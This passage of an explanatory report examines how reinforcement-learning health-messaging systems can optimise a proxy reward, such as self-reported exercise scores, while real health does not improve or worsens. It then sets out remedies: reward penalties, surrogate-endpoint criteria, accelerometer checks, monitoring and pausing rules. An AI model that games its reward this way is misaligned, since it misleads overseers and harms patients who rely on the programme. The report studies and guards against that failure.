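With a questionnaire, this guarantee could require a very large penalty. Suppose the trusted policy sends two messages equally often, so that D is 1 for a policy that always sends one of them. If r is 0.37, the average correlation that Prince and colleagues found between reported and measured activity, the penalty for that switch is 0.93 standard deviations. Switching gains only half the difference between the two messages, so the better one would have to raise scores by 1.86 standard deviations more than the other. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the difference would have to be 0.87 standard deviations. Few messages could do that,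 so the programme would keep its original mix. Designers can use a weaker penalty, but they lose the guarantee.

The evidence comes from simulations and from training language models, and none of it involves health messages. One test used the glucose simulator with the two rewards swapped, so the proxy emphasised saving money on insulin and the true reward was the patient's health. The trusted policy scored −72,600 on health (higher is better), and optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the score to −599,000. A penalty on both the insulin doses and the resulting glucose levels gave −47,600, while a penalty on the doses alone gave −74,800, no better than the trusted policy. These results are for the best penalty strength, which a real programme could not identify without measuring health.

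For a contextual bandit, penalising unusual actions is enough, because the method assumes that actions do not change future states. A multi-step system such as mDiabetes would also need a penalty for leading people into unusual states.

### Redesigning the score-improvement reward

A programme like mDiabetes could fix several faults in its reward without any new measurements. For each category, let s be the previous score, s′ the new score and w the category's value to health. A better reward would be

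r = Σ w·[ (s′ − s) + m·(s′ − 1) ]

The first part deducts points when a score falls. The second gives a small credit m for each week that a person spends above the lowest score, so the system gains from helping someone stay well. With one category, w = 1 and m = 0.1, the score paths from the earlier comparison earn these totals:

| Scores at six measurements | Total if only rises count | Total with the new reward |
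|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2 | −0.3 |

Whether a person starts at 1 or 3, the system now receives more reward when they reach the top score and stay there than when their score repeatedly drops back.

The weights address the bias towards easy gains. In the earlier example, a knowledge message raised the knowledge score by an average of 0.4 points, and an exercise message raised the activity score by 0.1. The system will select the exercise message only if a point of activity has more than four times the weight of a point of knowledge. Designers may not know the exact ratio, but they need to know whether it is above or below four. They should also avoid counting a benefit twice, since knowledge prevents diabetes mainly by changing behaviour that other scores already measure.

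Missing answers need a separate correction. The system should learn only from replies, rather than count silence as no improvement, and weight each reply by 1/p, where p is the estimated probability that such a person would reply. In the earlier example, the original reward gave message A 0.09 points and message B 0.12, although A helped more people. Dividing by their reply rates of 30% and 60% gives 0.3 and 0.2, which puts A ahead.

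This correction works only if people who improve are no more likely to reply than similar people who don't improve. Suppose everyone who improves after message B replies, but only half of the others do. The overall reply rate is still 60%, but B's corrected reward becomes 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 0.33, and B wrongly scores higher than A. The correction also makes learning noisier, because each answer gets a large weight when few people reply.

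The score can still miss exercise, because a person who walks to the temple may answer "never" to a question about yoga and running. It also cannot show further improvement in someone who already has the top fruit score. And it can change just because the question changed, unless the system compares answers to the same question.

The new reward also does nothing about messages that lead people to report healthier habits without adopting them, and the credit for maintenance makes this worse. If a message leads someone to answer "daily" for ten weeks without exercising more, and their score rises from 2 to 3, the original reward gives 1 extra point and the new one gives 2, because the system gets another 0.1 points every week that the person repeats the answer.

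## Checking whether the reward still tracks health

Even a better reward formula relies on a guess about which measurements are associated with better health. Programmes can test that guess, and medical researchers have decades of experience testing surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure and tumour size.

### The heart drugs that raised mortality

People who have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die of heart problems. Doctors hoped that drugs that suppress these beats would prevent deaths, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The trial randomised only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the surrogate, the frequency of irregular beats, had improved in every participant.

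After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Of these deaths, irregular heart rhythms caused 43 in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The drugs suppressed mild irregularities but increased deaths from severe ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

The original correlation was real, possibly because a badly damaged heart causes both irregular beats and early death. If so, removing the beats would leave the damage in place. The drugs could also do harm that a count of irregular beats did not capture. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, therefore require more than correlation. A treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the clinical outcome.

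### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for deciding when a surrogate can replace the true outcome. Lecture slides from the University of Washington write the main one as

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Here T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is a person's group. Once researchers know S, also knowing Z should not help them predict T any better. S must also provide some information about T.

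The main condition fails when the two groups misreport by different amounts. In the earlier example, the control group overstated its weekly exercise by 30 minutes and the message group by 50. Someone who reports 150 minutes has therefore exercised for 120 minutes if they are in the control group, but 100 if they are in the message group.

A surrogate can also meet the criteria without causing the outcome. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria do not account for common causes, such as a healthy lifestyle that improves both the surrogate and the outcome.

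### Why one good trial is not enough

*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two links between a surrogate and an outcome. The individual-level link shows whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. The trial-level link shows whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Researchers need several randomised trials to estimate the trial-level link.

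The main example is breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery. Patients whose tumours had disappeared by the time of surgery had less than half the rate of later recurrence or death (hazard ratio 0.44). But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on tumour disappearance explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on recurrence and death (95% confidence interval 0% to 25%). The trials tested very different treatments, which may have weakened the link. In another group of breast cancer trials, the effect on survival without a recurrence explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

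Doctors can weaken the trial-level link by using the surrogate to decide treatment. If they give stronger treatment to patients whose tumours remain, those patients may eventually do as well as those whose tumours disappeared. Something similar would happen in a messaging programme if frontline workers visited everyone with a low activity score.

A surrogate can also become less reliable over time. In an early analysis of advanced bowel cancer trials, treatments' effects on how long the disease stayed stable explained 98% of the variation in their effects on survival. In a later analysis of more trials, the figure was 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that new treatments, given after the disease has progressed, may weaken such links.

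When several trials are available, researchers can calculate a *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest gain in the surrogate that predicts a real benefit. Suppose earlier messaging trials show that measured exercise rises by half as much as reported exercise, give or take 8 minutes a day. The designers of a new programme could then confidently predict a real gain only if reported exercise rose by more than 16 minutes a day.

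### The surrogate paradox

CAST is an example of the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that goes with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome itself worse. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule it out:

- people with higher surrogate values tend to have better outcomes
- the treatment shifts surrogate values upwards, or at least does not lower them
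- among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do at least as well as those who did not

The example of the two people who both report 150 minutes shows that inflated answers violate the last condition. A higher score can therefore no longer rule out that the messages reduce exercise, though inflated answers don't mean that they do.

Researchers can check these conditions only in a study that measures both the surrogate and the outcome. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) describes a way to assess the risk of harm when a new study measures only the surrogate. Researchers take the relationship between surrogate and outcome from the first study, alter it in many plausible ways, and calculate the effect on the outcome that each version implies for the new study. If small alterations often produce a harmful effect, relying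 on the surrogate is risky. The result depends on how much alteration the researchers consider plausible, and they can't check that judgment in the new study because it doesn't measure the outcome.

This problem arises more often with a learning system than with a drug, because a drug stays the same after its trial while the algorithm keeps changing which messages it sends. An earlier check that questionnaire scores track health can therefore go out of date.

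### What trial reports should disclose

Two guidelines published in 2024 set out what researchers should disclose when a trial's main outcome is a surrogate. SPIRIT-Surrogate covers protocols, written before a trial, and CONSORT-Surrogate covers reports of the results. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) cite a review of trials from 2005 and 2006 in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. In that review, only 37 of the 109 reports that used a surrogate as the main outcome discussed whether it was valid.

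Under the CONSORT guideline, researchers should name the surrogate and the outcome it replaces, explain why they used it, and present the evidence that it is valid for the trial's treatment and population, or state that there is none. They should also report whether the trial was large and long enough to detect harms, and how they plan to confirm the result on the real outcome. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* adds that a protocol should list the other surrogates the team considered. Both guidelines include an item on whether participants are told about the surrogate before enrolling, but neither guideline team could find a published trial that had reported this.

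Under the guidelines, researchers testing a programme like mDiabetes would have to explain that they used reported exercise as a proxy for diabetes, and why they chose it over accelerometers or blood tests. But the guidelines cover the trial's main outcome, not an algorithm's reward. A report of LowSalt4Life 2 could present the sodium results in full without mentioning that the algorithm was rewarded for app openings, so the designers' separate account of the reward is useful.

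Drug regulators sometimes accept a surrogate provisionally. Buyse and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration allows early approval of breast cancer drugs based on tumour disappearance, but requires evidence of long-term benefit for full approval. A health service could similarly start a messaging programme based on questionnaire scores and set a date by which the programme must show an improvement in blood sugar.

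### Randomising every message

A *micro-randomised trial* randomises, at each occasion when a programme could send a message, whether to send one or which one to send. HeartSteps, the six-week activity study, had up to 210 such occasions per person. On each one, the app sent a suggestion to walk, a suggestion to stand up and move briefly, or nothing. Walton and colleagues explain that the researchers left out occasions when a suggestion would be unsafe or pointless, such as when the phone's sensors indicated the person was driving or already walking. The results therefore apply only to the remaining occasions.

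Because chance decides who gets a message and when, researchers can estimate its effect on any outcome they record afterwards. If A is 1 when the app sends the message and 0 when it does not, and p is the probability of sending it, the effect on an outcome Y is the average of

A·Y / p − (1 − A)·Y / (1 − p)

The probabilities matter when a learning algorithm chooses them. If the algorithm sends exercise messages mostly on sunny days, the effect of the weather would look like an effect of the messages in a simple comparison. Dividing by p corrects this by giving more weight to the rarer choice on each kind of day.

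To check a reward, researchers can apply the formula twice, first setting Y to the reward and then to measured behaviour. Suppose an exercise message raises the next activity score by 0.3 points on average but adds no minutes of activity measured by an accelerometer. The algorithm would learn to send the message, but it should not, because the second calculation would show no increase in measured activity.

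mDiabetes would need one change to allow this. Its weekly questions followed up the topics of earlier messages, so people who had just received food messages might not be asked about exercise. The programme would have to ask some of them anyway, to learn what they would have answered without an exercise message.

The method needs fewer people than a conventional trial because it compares each person's weeks with one another. If 100 people wore accelerometers for 25 weeks and received an exercise message in a randomly chosen half of those weeks, there would be 1,250 weeks with the message and 1,250 without. If a person's daily activity varied from week to week with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.7 minutes a day.

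With many messages, the same data could provide a version of the trial-level test, in which researchers check whether messages with larger effects on the reward also have larger effects on behaviour. They need to allow for chance, because a message that happened to go out in several sunny weeks will seem to improve both.

A micro-randomised trial mainly measures short-term effects. Everyone in the trial receives a mixture of messages, so testing whether six months of the programme lowers HbA1c requires a comparison between groups.

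### Keeping an outcome away from the algorithm

If an algorithm never receives a health measurement, it cannot select messages for their effect on that measurement. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, which tested an app that adjusted pelvic floor exercises, drinking and toilet schedules for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The reward combined how well a patient followed the plan, how many tasks he completed and how much he used the app, with penalties for abrupt or excessive changes to the plan. The researchers left clinical outcomes out of the reward and used them for evaluation afterwards.

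Sixteen men used the app for three months. The median number of leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day, and the median weight of urine leaked in a one-hour pad test fell from 8.5 to 3.5 grams. The pilot had no control group, and 11 of the men had undergone surgery only one to three months before. Many would probably have improved anyway, so the results do not show that the app worked or that the reward was well chosen.

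The reward was also not fully separate from the clinical outcomes. Fan and colleagues write that these outcomes played no direct part in the reward, but elsewhere they explain that penalties fell when a patient reported fewer leaks. Changes that led men to record fewer leaks in their diaries could therefore have raised the algorithm's reward. The pad test is the better check, because a patient cannot change its result by forgetting to record a leak.

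Withholding an outcome does not protect it from errors that it shares with the reward. The final mDiabetes interviews and the weekly questions both relied on self-reports, so a message that taught someone to describe a walk as exercise could have raised scores on both without making that person more active.

Designers can also undo the protection of an independent measure by using it to choose the reward. Suppose a team pilots 10 equally good versions of a reward and keeps the one with the best accelerometer result. If each result has a standard error of 3 minutes, the winner will appear about 4.6 minutes better than average by chance. To judge the version it chose, the team would need new participants or an outcome it had not yet looked at.

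### Checking a sample with accelerometers

In a programme with hundreds of participants, researchers can lend accelerometers to a random sample from each group, rather than to everyone, and compare the readings with what the same people report. They should draw the sample before the programme begins rather than ask for volunteers, who may be unusually active or honest.

For a programme like mDiabetes, suppose daily activity has a standard deviation σ of 25 minutes and the researchers want to detect a difference δ of 10 minutes between groups. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance threshold, the number of people in each group is

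n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

which comes to 98, or about 100. The 25 minutes is an assumption, and the answer changes quickly with the details:

| Situation | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation 25 minutes, difference 10 minutes | about 98 |
| Standard deviation 20 minutes, as in the UPBEAT pilot | about 63 |
| One in five people returns no usable data | about 123 |
| Whole villages assigned to each group, 10 people measured in each village | about 142 |
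| Difference of 5 minutes | about 390 |
| Difference of 2 minutes, roughly the extra walking in PEARL | about 2,450 |

The row for villages assumes that neighbours are slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.05. Assigning people in the same village to different groups would avoid the loss of precision this causes, but neighbours might then share their messages.

A sample of 100 per group is therefore too small to detect the modest benefits that messaging programmes usually produce, but large enough to expose a large reported benefit that did not happen. Researchers can test for this directly by subtracting each person's measured minutes from their reported minutes and comparing the groups' average gaps. If reports have a standard deviation of 40 minutes and correlate with device measurements at 0.37 (the average Prince and colleagues found), a sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting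 a 15-minute difference between the groups' average gaps.

The analysis should include everyone in the sample, whether or not they answered the weekly questions, because counting only responders can make the messages look beneficial when they are not. Some data will still be missing because people lose the device or stop using it. Researchers can test how much this matters by assuming the missing people did worse. If 20% of the message group is missing and those people exercised 10 minutes less than the rest, the group's true average is 2 minutes lower than the measured average.

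### What the results would mean

Suppose the group with the learning system reports 20 more minutes of exercise a day than the comparison group, but the accelerometers show no difference. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the measured difference would run from about −7 to 7 minutes, so a real gain of 20 minutes would be very unlikely. The programme should stop rewarding reported exercise until it knows why the two measures disagree. The messages may have led people to overstate their exercise, but people may also have taken up swimming or farm work that the devices recorded poorly. Interviews with a few participants could help distinguish these explanations.

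This conclusion requires a test of the gap between the reported and measured differences. It doesn't follow from the reported difference being statistically significant and the measured one not. If the reported gain were 12 minutes and the gain measured by devices were 6, the interval for the measured gain would run from about −1 to 13, and the two measures might well agree.

If scores and device readings both rise, the programme has reason to keep using the reward. But the result would apply only to the messages sent during the check, and the algorithm might later find others that raise the score without increasing exercise. It also wouldn't show whether the extra exercise improved anyone's blood sugar. And if the comparison group received no messages, the gain could come from receiving messages at all rather than from the algorithm's choice of them.

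If neither rises, the check reveals little about the reward, because the algorithm may have learned too little to raise even its own score. The next step would be to examine the weekly reward records, then the reply rate and how many times the system tried each message.

Device readings could also rise while scores stay flat. The questionnaire would then be missing real improvements, such as walks to the temple, and rewriting the question might be enough to fix this.

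### Monitoring a live system

An evaluation at the end of a programme comes too late for the people who took part. Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, had a monitoring system that ran throughout its trial. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* describes three levels of alert:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Could harm participants or ruin the trial's data | The algorithm selects far too many prompts |
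| Yellow | Stops the algorithm from learning or personalising | Sensor data fails to arrive |
| Green | Needs recording so that researchers can adjust their analysis | A missed update |

The system found real faults. As more people joined, requests for app data exceeded a limit and came back empty, so the algorithm could not determine some participants' current state. Staff also noticed that only a small fraction of participants had prompts scheduled. Another part of the software had timed out before the algorithm replied and had sent out blank schedules. As of spring 2024, the algorithm had caused no red alerts.

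Each time the Oralytics algorithm chose prompts, it produced a schedule for the next 70 days so that the app could keep working if the connection failed. After the first two weeks, the schedule gave each prompt a 50% chance of being sent. If the algorithm could not choose prompts at all, the app used a 50% chance throughout. The algorithm did not learn from damaged data.

These checks would not detect a reward that had stopped tracking health. A system could pass all of them by sending the right number of messages, receiving every answer on time and steadily raising its reward, even if nobody exercised more. However, Oralytics saved the raw sensor data and the probability of every prompt, which would allow researchers to recalculate the results with a different reward. The incontinence app sent recommendations to a clinician when the algorithm's confidence was low, which happened in 3 of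 the 16 cases. This would not detect the problem either, because an algorithm can have high confidence even when its reward is misleading.

### When to pause

CAST's organisers stopped the encainide and flecainide groups early because too many patients had died. They could see this because they were counting deaths as well as abnormal heartbeats. A messaging programme likewise needs a pausing rule based on something other than its reward. Researchers who follow SPIRIT's standard items specify in advance when they will look at interim results and who can stop the trial.

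The programme could check the gap between reported and measured exercise every month, with 50 new people wearing devices in each group. Over six months, these checks would have a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold. A stricter threshold would keep that chance below 5%, but it would trigger a pause only if the gap differed between the groups by about 20 minutes or more. The monthly checks would therefore catch severe inflation of the answers but miss moderate inflation. The larger final sample has a better chance of finding moderate inflation.

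A false alarm matters less here than in a drug trial, because the programme can continue while the algorithm is paused. mDiabetes could have switched everyone to the static messages, whose recipients did about as well in the final interviews. With a fallback like this, designers might reasonably accept more false alarms to catch smaller problems. They would have more reason to avoid false alarms if the fallback were known to be worse, or if frequent switching confused participants.
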